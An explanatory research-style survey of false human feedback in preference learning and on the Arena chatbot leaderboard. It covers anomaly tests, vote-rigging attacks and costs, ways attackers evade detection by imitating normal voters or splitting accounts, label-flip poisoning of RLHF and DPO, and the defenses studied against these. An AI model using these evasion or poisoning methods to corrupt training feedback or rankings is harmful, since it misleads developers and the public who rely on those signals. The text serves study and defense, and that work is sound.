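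A learner can respond faster by gradually forgetting old votes. RE-PO updates η after each batch by keeping 90% of the old value and adding 10% of the average w in the new batch. If each batch contains one vote from the attacker, and each false vote contradicts a prediction of 95%, η falls from 0.9 to just below 0.5 after seven votes. If the attacker lies only on pairs where the prediction is 60%, the same fall takes about 50 votes. Cao and colleagues tried five update rates and found that 10% gave the best result on two of three measures, but their test treated all labels as one person's and included no such attacker.

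Forgetting old votes is also useful for honest people, whose standards can change over time. But the more the learner forgets, the more easily a few unlucky votes can damage an honest person's score, because the record is shorter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for drifting standards, but an attacker who recognizes the calibration tasks can answer them honestly.

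Someone who opens new accounts doesn't have to build trust, because every new user starts with a reliability of 0.83. Public comparison platforms with many anonymous voters therefore need other ways to detect anomalous voters.

An attacker can also keep one account and lie about a single subject. Suppose the attacker always votes against replies that admit uncertainty, which appear in a tenth of the pairs, and agrees with the trusted answer on the rest. After 100 votes the mean reliability is 0.89, and the learner trusts the ten false votes nearly as much as the others. A separate record for that subject would have ten disagreements in ten votes and a mean of 0.45, but so would the record of an honest user who dislikes hesitant replies.

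## How well are dishonest voters caught on public comparison platforms?

Public comparison platforms catch crude manipulation fairly well but careful manipulation poorly. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. Its own statistical test caught about half of a sample of voters whose votes were obviously meaningless. In simulations by outside researchers, attackers who partly imitated normal voters mostly escaped detection.

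### A ranking instead of a trained chatbot

A visitor to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, types a question and gets replies from two anonymous language models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, the visitor can choose either reply, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting. The platform fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, which gives each language model one score, and publishes the resulting ranking.

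As in online preference learning, the platform picks the pairs and can use earlier votes to choose them. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule that favors pairs where one more vote would narrow the confidence interval the most. In a simulation, the rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as random selection did with 6,800.

The main difference is that the votes produce a ranking instead of training a chatbot, so the platform can delete a false vote it finds later and recalculate the scores. False votes are also less likely to stop a model from receiving honest ones. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena samples public models roughly evenly, with extra weight for new and leading ones, though it may retire a model when cheaper models have higher scores.

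Detection should also be easier than in chatbot training. The platform compares a limited number of models, so many people vote on the same pair, and the platform can work out the usual result from past votes without a reward model.

### The platform's test for anomalous users

Chiang and colleagues compare each vote with the historical votes on the same pair of models. The vote H is 1 if the second model wins and 0 if the first one does. With n earlier votes on the pair, the new vote gets the p-value

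p = (1 + number of earlier votes that are at least H) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that few earlier voters chose the second model. To judge a user after j votes, the test combines the p-values by Fisher's method:

Mⱼ = −2(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

It flags the user if Mⱼ reaches a threshold that a chi-squared variable with 2j degrees of freedom exceeds with probability α/5. It divides α by five because it checks each user five times. The checks come at random points within the first 100 votes so that nobody can prepare for them. Each internet address counts as a user.

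In pairs where the second model won 99 of 999 earlier votes, another vote for that model has p = 0.1 and adds 4.6 to the sum, while a vote for the favorite has p = 1 and adds nothing. With α = 0.1, the threshold after ten votes is 35.0. A voter who chooses the underdog eight times out of ten reaches 36.8 and is flagged, but one who chooses it seven times reaches only 32.2 and is not. An honest user would choose the underdog seven or more times about once in 110,000 tries, so the test is far more lenient than one would expect from α.

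The leniency comes from Fisher's method, which assumes that p-values from honest votes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that each vote adds 2 to the total on average. Votes with only two possible outcomes can't produce evenly spread p-values. On an evenly matched pair, a vote for the second model adds just 1.4, so someone who always chose the second model on such pairs would never reach the threshold.

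The formula as printed also works in only one direction, because a vote for the first model always has p = 1, however unpopular that model is. Covering both directions would require a second test with the order of the models reversed.

### What the test caught

Chiang and colleagues tried the method on 50 users. They had picked out 25 of them by hand as anomalous because their prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" 100 times. The other 25 were random users with at least 50 votes and normal-looking prompts. The full results in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) give these rates:

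| Setting | Anomalous users caught | Normal users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 93% |
| α = 0.3 | 21 of 25 (84%) | 8 of 25 (32%) | 72% |

At α = 0.1, 13 of the 14 flagged users were anomalous, and 24 of the 36 unflagged users were normal. The true positive rate was therefore 52%, and the false positive rate was 4%. The paper's text reports a true positive rate of 90% and a true negative rate of 60–70%, but those figures match the share of flagged users who were anomalous and the share of unflagged users who were normal.

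Precision would be much lower on the live site, because half of this sample was anomalous. If 20 of 1,000 users are anomalous, the stricter setting would catch about 10 of them and flag about 39 normal users. The looser setting would catch 17 and flag more than 300 normal users. These estimates are rough, because the stricter setting's one false alarm among 25 normal users is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to 20%.

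The anomalous users were also identifiable from their prompts, and someone trying to promote a model would probably be more careful. Chiang and colleagues report that the test missed users who behaved abnormally only some of the time. The test also depends on users casting enough votes. By January 2024 the site had about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and a user who stops after three votes has about a 14% chance of reaching any of the five checks.

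### How many bad votes change a ranking?

An early answer came in December 2024 from Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. It is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are old and the dataset held only 55,000 votes. The researchers replaced some of the votes with random ones, as careless users might cast, or let an attacker cast some in favor of a target model. The table shows the rank of three models:

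| Model | Original | Random, 1% | Random, 5% | Random, 10% | Attack, 1% | Attack, 5% | Attack, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 21 | 17 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 | 34 | 34 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 | 36 | 32 | 28 |

Random votes moved models both up and down the ranking, probably because they narrow the gaps between scores and reorder models that were already close. Llama-2-7b dropped two places when 1% of votes were meant to help it, so shifts that small may be noise. The three models together appeared in less than a tenth of the comparisons, which made them easier to move than models with more votes.

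Huang and colleagues (2025) later ran simulations using about 1.7 million real votes in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They estimated that moving one of the top five models by a single place would take between 163 and 3,125 false votes. The highest figure was for a model that already had 77,509 votes. The attacker would need many more conversations than votes, from 10,000 to 196,000, because the target model appears in only a small share of comparisons.

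False votes change a new model's win rate more than an established model's. Arena lists a model once its score has stabilized, which takes at least 1,000 votes. If a model has won half of 1,000 votes, 100 false votes in its favor raise its win rate to 54.5%. The same 100 votes would raise the win rate of a model that has won half of 50,000 votes to only 50.1%.

When two models are nearly tied, very few votes can change their order. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would change the order most. Removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to change first place, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. The two votes needn't have been false, and the result reflects how close the leaders were more than it reflects dishonesty. Chiang and colleagues'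 ranking method reduces this problem by placing one model below another only when their confidence intervals don't overlap, so two near-equal leaders would share first place.

The Decoder reports that the researchers who found the two-vote result advise platforms to screen for outlying votes. But an outlying vote may well be honest. When Berkeley graduate students carefully rechecked a sample of Arena comparisons, they agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore doubt that a platform can pick out individual careless votes. They think comparing a user's overall ranking of models with other people's is more promising, because people who disagree about single replies tend to agree more about which models are better.

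### Defenses based on voting patterns

Two studies from January 2025 tested defenses by adding simulated false votes to real ones. One is by Huang and colleagues, and the other is *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* by Min, Pang and colleagues. Both assume that an attacker can usually tell which model wrote an anonymous reply. A narrow attack manipulates only comparisons that include the target model. A broad attack also manipulates other comparisons, which works because each model's Bradley–Terry score depends on the others' scores. With 20,000 false votes, narrow attacks raised their targets by about four places on average and broad ones by about ten.

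**Repeated answers.** An attacker focused on one target might skip every comparison without it, or call it a tie. Min and colleagues suspended users who gave the same response many times in a row, and discarded their next 200 votes. Even with a limit of 100 repetitions, this removed 80% of the gain from an attack that skipped those comparisons. The method doesn't work against attackers who vary their answers. The limit is high enough to spare nearly all regular voters, but it could affect honest visitors who use the site for free answers and rarely vote.

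Huang and colleagues calculated how likely a user's whole voting record would be if the user voted like the average visitor. They flagged anyone whose record was less likely than 99% of the records from many simulated normal users. This detected attackers who voted at random in comparisons that didn't include their target model, but failed to detect attackers who followed the public ranking in those comparisons.

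Min and colleagues tried the same test against broad attacks. It detected one version well, but when the attacker cast about a fifth of the votes honestly, detection fell to 20% while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Another version was hard to detect even without honest votes.

By design, the test should flag about 1% of honest users, or 900 out of 90,000, if they all vote like the average visitor. People with unusual tastes or questions don't, so the test could flag them more often. Honest voting may also drift from the historical pattern, since *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters' standards have risen.

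A likelihood test can also miss an attacker whose target is already popular. Suppose the target wins 70% of honest votes, and an attacker chooses it 50 times out of 50. Each of these votes has a probability of 0.7, so the attacker's record has a higher likelihood than that of a typical honest user, who sometimes chooses the opponent. The test therefore does not flag the attacker, although an honest user would vote this way less than once in ten million tries.

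*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes a check that would catch this attacker. It looks for users whose votes always improve the same model's position, since honest votes should have mixed effects. But if the attacker spreads the votes over many accounts with three votes each, the check would also flag about a third of honest users. The paper also acknowledges that manipulation is hard to detect when a group shares the work or a user manipulates only some votes.

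Attackers can imitate normal voters because the ranking is public, so Huang and colleagues tested a ranking with random noise added to the scores. Attackers who copied this ranking also copied its errors, and more noise made them easier to detect. However, honest readers also see the models in the wrong order. The method also conflicts with open data, because anyone with all the votes could recalculate the true scores. LMArena promised to release all votes behind the public ranking in its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which is now out of date. Arena now promises to release only a fraction of its data.

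**Filtering unlikely votes.** Attackers with many accounts can keep each record short, so Min and colleagues also tried judging votes one at a time. Their filter discards a vote for the underdog if the favorite's historical win rate is above a cutoff. The table shows how many places a model that started in 92nd place gained under different attacks:

| Attack | Cutoff 90% | Cutoff 80% | Cutoff 70% |
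|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, skipping other comparisons | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Narrow, voting normally otherwise | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Broad, using past votes | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Broad, using only public scores | 9 | 9 | 7 |

In most cases, even the strictest filter left dishonest voters with more than half of their gain, because many useful false votes back the expected winner or are cast on closely matched pairs.

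The filter can also remove many honest votes. With a cutoff of 70%, a pair that honest voters split 75 to 25 loses a quarter of its votes, leaving only votes for the favorite, while a pair that splits 69 to 31 loses none. The scores would greatly exaggerate the first gap and leave the second unchanged. In Chiang and colleagues' sample, Arena users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the much weaker Llama-2-13b 81% of the time, and the two experts did so 89% and 87% of the time. A filter with an 80% cutoff would discard every vote for Llama-2-13b in this pair, including votes the experts would have cast themselves.

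### Raising the cost of voting

A platform can also make false votes expensive without deciding which votes are false. Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack with N actions as

⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognizing the target model

where m is the number of actions the platform allows per account. Without any defenses, only the last term matters, and they estimated it at $440. The real site already had some defenses at the time, so this was a baseline and not the actual price.

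Requiring a login raises the attacker's cost per account, and a lower m forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. Most honest users already have an email address or phone number and can log in easily, but some may behave differently or stay away once they are no longer anonymous. Huang and colleagues suggest setting m at the median number of queries that honest users make, which would restrict about half of them.

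Other measures make each action slower or more expensive. A CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to stop automated programs, also slows honest users at every vote. Ignoring repeated prompts, or giving them less weight, forces the attacker to prepare new ones, at an estimated $2.20 each. In the simulation, moving the second-ranked model to first place took 45,000 conversations, which would cost $99,000 at that price. Discounting repeated prompts is less effective if the target model's replies contain a hidden pattern that its developer can recognize, and it also reduces the influence of honest people who ask common questions.

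The $99,000 estimate assumes a narrow attack, which wastes most conversations because the target model doesn't appear in them. A broad attack can use nearly all of them but has to recognize many models instead of one. Huang and colleagues conclude that defenses can make manipulation much more expensive but can't stop a wealthy attacker, who could hire many people to vote.

### How many false votes can a ranking withstand?

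A platform can also state how many false votes a result would survive. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) does this for pairs of models, using 1,799,991 real Arena votes. If one model leads another by Δ votes, the lead survives Δ − 1 forged votes or ⌈Δ/2⌉ − 1 flipped ones. A lead of 600 to 500 survives 99 forged votes but only 49 flipped ones, because each flip takes a vote from one model and gives it to the other.

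These counts apply to the votes already collected. A guarantee about what honest voters prefer in general must also allow for chance, and for one pair of models this lowered the tolerance by 10% for forged votes and 12% for flipped ones. The guarantee holds however the platform chooses pairs, as long as each pair is fixed before the vote.

Like uncertainty weighting, this approach deals with the influence of false votes without identifying any of them. Honest voters lose nothing, because the platform keeps all their votes. But the approach can't settle a close contest, since a single flipped vote can turn a two-vote lead into a tie.

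### Current defenses and known cases

Zhao and colleagues report that by late 2024 the site used two commercial bot detectors, a daily limit on votes per IP address, the test for anomalous users, and a filter for the most common prompts. Huang and colleagues worked with the site, which was adding logins and another bot check when their study appeared.

It is unclear which of these defenses remain. Arena's policy of April 2026 doesn't describe any checks on voters. According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts only votes cast while the models are anonymous toward the ranking, and invites people to vote as often as they like. The platform may have private checks, since attackers could use a public description to avoid them. *Leaderboard Hacking*, published in November 2026, still describes models as easy to identify from their replies and recommends verified logins.

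No confirmed case of vote rigging on the platform seems to have become public by December 2026. Its operators said in the study by Huang and colleagues that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak evidence that none took place, since the site's bot detectors had failed to stop a program that Zhao and colleagues used in October 2024 to send 100 queries to the live site and submit votes. They voted only for ties to avoid affecting the results.

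The known controversies involve the companies that supply the models. In 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of Llama 4 tuned to appeal to voters. It ranked second, but the public release lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Arena now requires companies that want an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one they will release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticized companies' private testing of models on the platform, and Arena defended the integrity of its ranking. A test for dishonest voters would not have helped in either case, because the voters could have been honest.

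## Which false feedback can no method detect?

No method can detect false feedback if honest people with different preferences would have produced the same record. This can happen when an attacker flips more labels than the learner allows for, when the false labels all fit some other reward function, or when one person controls every answer to a question.

### When nobody knows how many labels are false

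The regret bounds for RCDB and Oh's newer RCDP-UCB assume that the developer knows the corruption budget C, but few developers could say in advance how many votes will be false. Di and colleagues therefore also analyze a version of RCDB in which the developer picks a *tolerance threshold* C̄, the number of flips the learner should withstand. C̄ then replaces C in the formulas for the weights and the confidence radius. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, the regret is at most of order

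(d√T + dC̄)/κ

With more flips, the only remaining bound is of order T, which a learner would satisfy even if it showed the worst pair in every round. Actual performance may decline gradually, but the theorem no longer limits the decline.

The regret bound depends on the threshold C̄, even if no one flips a label. With T = 10,000 votes, √T is 100. A threshold of 100 raises √T + C̄ from 100 to 200, so the bound at most doubles. A threshold of 1,000 raises the sum to 1,100, eleven times the original. A threshold of about √T is therefore the largest that leaves the order of the regret unchanged, and He and colleagues use this value in their version for numerical rewards.

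A threshold of √T covers 1% of the labels in a run of 10,000 votes, but only 0.1% in a run of a million. The share of careless votes doesn't shrink as a run gets longer. If 5% of votes are random clicks, about 2.5% of the labels are false. In a run of 10,000, that is 250 false labels, which is above the threshold of 100. Random clicks do less harm than the worst case, so the learner may still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

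### Why a better algorithm would not help

He and colleagues prove that for any algorithm whose regret is near-optimal when all feedback is honest, a strong adversary can make the regret grow in proportion to T with corruption on the order of √T. The proof compares two situations that the algorithm can't tell apart.

Suppose a learner picks one of 11 options in each of 10,000 rounds and sees its reward without noise. In the first situation, all feedback is honest. One option gives a reward of 1/4 and the other ten give 1/8. The learner is efficient, with an expected regret of at most 125. Each inferior choice adds 1/8 to the regret, so the learner makes at most 1,000 of them on average. At least one of the ten inferior options, call it X, is therefore chosen at most 100 times on average, and fewer than 200 times with probability at least one half.

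In the second situation, X has a true reward of 3/8 and is the best option. Whenever the learner picks X, the adversary lowers the observed reward to 1/8. The learner sees the same rewards as before, so it makes the same choices. With a probability of at least one half, it picks X fewer than 200 times and loses at least 1/8 in each of the other 9,800 or more rounds. Its regret is then at least 1,225, almost ten times the limit of 125 in the honest case. The adversary has changed fewer than 200 rewards by 1/4 each, a total corruption of less than 50.

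The learner's efficiency makes it vulnerable. Because it soon stops trying options that look inferior, the adversary can falsify all the learner's data on one of them with only a few changes. The learner also cannot detect that the corruption has exceeded its threshold, because its observations are the same as in an honest run.

The proof uses numerical rewards, but Di and colleagues also apply the result to comparisons. An example suggests why it carries over. Suppose X would win 60% of honest votes against the current favorite. An adversary who sees the true answers can reverse a third of X's wins, lowering X's share to 40%, which an inferior option might get from honest votes. Over 200 comparisons, this takes about 40 flips.

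For a run of 10,000 votes, the figure of 100 flips is a rough scale rather than an exact limit on how many flips are safe. The theorems leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

A developer can make a learner more tolerant of false feedback by accepting slower learning. He et al. show that a learner whose regret on honest data is at most R can withstand corruption of order R/d, and that no algorithm can do better, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With T = 10,000 votes, a learner with regret of order dT^0.75 instead of d√T has about ten times the regret on honest data and can tolerate about ten times as many flipped votes.

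The limit doesn't apply to weak adversaries, who must decide on their corruption before the learner chooses. Against them, a technique by Wei and colleagues (2022) removes an algorithm's need for C as an input. According to He and colleagues, combining it with their own algorithm gives the same order of regret as a known budget would. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) extends such guarantees to cases where the available options depend on those in earlier rounds. In the example with 11 options, the corruption measure for weak adversaries includes the change to X's reward in all 10,000 rounds, even when the learner picks something else. The same deception would therefore use up a budget of 2,500 instead of 50. A chatbot developer can't rely on this difference, because hostile users are strong adversaries.

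### False labels that fit another reward function

A false label can stand out because it conflicts with other labels. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no reward function fits the labels, so either the labels or the model is wrong. False labels that all follow one alternative reward function don't create such conflicts.

In the running example, the true weights are (2, 1) for accuracy and brevity. Suppose the learner instead receives votes that follow the weights (2, −1), as if people liked long replies. A reply that is one point briefer and equally accurate then wins 27% of votes instead of 73%. Once the learner has fitted these votes, its average surprise on such pairs is 0.58, the same as with honest votes. The learner has the wrong sign for brevity, but the votes can't reveal the error because users who really preferred long replies would have voted the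 same way.

Yang, Lyu and colleagues prove in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* that this problem can arise in online learning. False answers can follow the Bradley–Terry model for a substitute reward function, and the learner then settles on behavior that is best under that function. In their simulation, an agent on a grid learned to move down, although the true reward favored moving right.

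*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the true scores of the options if at least half of the voters are dishonest and may lie in any way, including by coordinating. Suppose 50 honest people vote according to one set of scores and 50 liars vote according to another. The votes would look the same if the second set were true and the first 50 people were the liars, so an algorithm that gets one case right must get the other wrong.

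Datar and colleagues can recover the scores when honest voters are in the majority. Their algorithm has many voters compare the same item with a series of others, and drops voters whose combined answers are too far from the median. The number of voters their theorem requires for each pair rises steeply as the dishonest share approaches one half. Compared with the number required when 25% of voters are dishonest, it is about six times as high at 40% and 625 times as high at 49%. The algorithm must also assign comparisons to voters before any votes arrive, so the guarantee doesn't cover a learner that uses earlier votes to choose the next pair.

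Datar and colleagues don't try to identify every dishonest voter, because some barely affect the result and removing them would also discard their useful votes on other pairs.

### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question works well against independent mistakes. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong with probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

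or 5.8% of the time. With eleven answers, this falls to 1.2%.

The improvement shrinks quickly if one person controls several of the answers. In the table, the attacker always gives the wrong answer and the other voters still have a 20% chance of being wrong:

| Answers the attacker controls | Chance that the majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 or more | 100% |

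An attacker who controls every answer can make them all agree, so asking more often only makes the false answer look better established.

Honest people can also share a mistake. Suppose each person is still wrong 20% of the time overall, but on 10% of the questions a persuasive wrong reply misleads everyone. If the remaining errors are independent, the majority of five is wrong about 11% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring this below 10%. Asking the same person again may add even less. Datar and colleagues assume that a voter who sees the same pair twice gives the same answer, so repeats have to go to different people.

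Yang and colleagues base a defense on repetition. Their learner compares each new behavior with a fixed reference m times and turns the share of wins into an estimated reward. The defense assumes that the attacker can flip at most C of the m answers about any one behavior. It then raises the observed share o to

o + γ(1 − o), where γ = C/(C + m)

With m = 100 and C = 10, a share of 20% becomes 27%, 50% becomes 55%, and 90% becomes 91%. Low shares rise the most because an attacker may have pushed them down. The order of the behaviors stays the same, but the higher estimates make the learner more likely to keep exploring options it might otherwise abandon.

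This correction can't fully undo the attack, because ten flips can lower a share by 10 percentage points and the correction adds at most 9.1. The guarantee therefore also requires enough repetition that C flips barely matter, and once C is large, the number of answers must grow in proportion to it. Yang and colleagues write that no algorithm can defend against the attack if the attacker has no limit.

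In their simulation, the defended learner chose the best action in 97.7% of 25 million cases, the same rate as an ordinary learner that wasn't attacked. But the settings they list imply about 8 trillion answers per behavior, of which the attacker could flip about 1.4 million, or one in 5.7 million. They also don't compare the defended learner with an undefended one under the same limited attack. So the experiment is consistent with the theorem but weak evidence that the correction helps against a serious attack.

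### What trusted answers and independent sources add

A developer can settle some of these ambiguities with a few answers known to be honest, for example from its own staff. In the example where the brevity weight is reversed, ten trusted answers on pairs that differ by one point of brevity would typically favor the true weights by about 100 to 1. Trusted answers help only if they concern the disputed preference. If the ten pairs differed only in accuracy, both sets of weights would predict the same answers, so the developer couldn't tell which set was right.

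Trusted answers can also serve as hidden checks on individual people, like the gold pairs in Crowd-BT. Someone who lies on a random fifth of questions and otherwise makes no mistakes has about a 1% chance of passing all 20 checks in a set of 20. But someone who lies only about replies that admit uncertainty will pass every check that doesn't include such a reply.

Independent sources make it harder for one attacker to supply most of the answers to a question. Who controls the accounts matters more than how many there are, because five accounts with the same owner provide one opinion. Five people recruited separately are closer to the independent answers that the 5.8% figure assumes.

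### A guarantee for any set of K flips

A developer without trusted answers can still try to limit the damage. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) presents a defense for DPO on fixed datasets. In the model the paper analyzes, flipping a label shifts the training gradient by a fixed multiple of the feature difference φ, whatever the chatbot has learned so far. The developer can therefore tell from the length of φ, before training starts, how much damage a flip could do.

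Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons with the longest feature differences. A softer version keeps them but reduces their weight. Like uncertainty weighting, both versions ignore the labels and don't try to identify the false ones.

The guarantee covers every possible set of up to K flips. It limits how far the trained parameters can be, at any step, from those that ordinary DPO would have reached with honest labels. Part of the allowed distance accounts for the honest information that trimming discards, and the rest for flips among the comparisons that remain. The proof makes three assumptions:

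- K is at least the true number of flips.
- The logarithm of each reply's probability is linear in fixed features, apart from a normalizing term.
- Training stays within a bounded region.

If K is too low, the guarantee is void. If it is too high, the method discards more honest data than necessary.

The explicit bound for Trim-K doesn't show that trimming is better than ordinary DPO. Let S be the sum of the K largest gradient shifts that flips could cause, and N the number of comparisons. With ordinary DPO, K flips can move the average gradient by at most S/N. The bound for Trim-K is S/N plus further terms, so it is never smaller. Yang, Xu and Lai caution that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

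In their main experiments, they flipped 30% of the comparisons (48,000 of 160,000), which they call a severe stress test. The table shows how far the resulting policies were from one trained on honest labels, where 0 means no difference. The "penalty" keeps the parameters close to their starting values.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the longest feature differences | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
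| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random flips at a known rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Trim-K worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Against the targeted attack, which aimed to move the chatbot toward a chosen policy, it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO unless the researchers added the penalty. The correction for random flips was the best method under random flips and by far the worst under the targeted attack, which shows how much a method's performance can depend on assuming the right kind of flips.

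Trim-K detected random flips with about 30% precision and recall, no better than removing comparisons at random. Under the targeted attack, both were 42%.

Another test suggests that a developer can't find the number of false labels by trying several values of K. The researchers flipped 20% of the labels and varied the assumed share of false labels from 0% to 32%. For each method and dataset, they chose the share that brought the policy closest to the one trained on honest labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. Even with this help, the chosen share was at least 20% in only 15 of 36 cases.

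### The assumption behind every method

All these methods assume that most feedback, or some identifiable part of it, is honest. Some assume an honest majority, whether through the tolerance threshold, a flip rate below one half, or an initial assumption that most users are reliable. Methods that use trusted answers don't need an honest majority, but the developer has to know which answers to trust.

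False votes may go undetected even when most votes are honest. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 votes are honest, but the other 100 are false and are the only votes on replies that admit uncertainty. A method can detect the error from the honest votes only if preferences about uncertainty are related to preferences on the other subjects. Otherwise, the developer needs trusted votes on replies that admit uncertainty.
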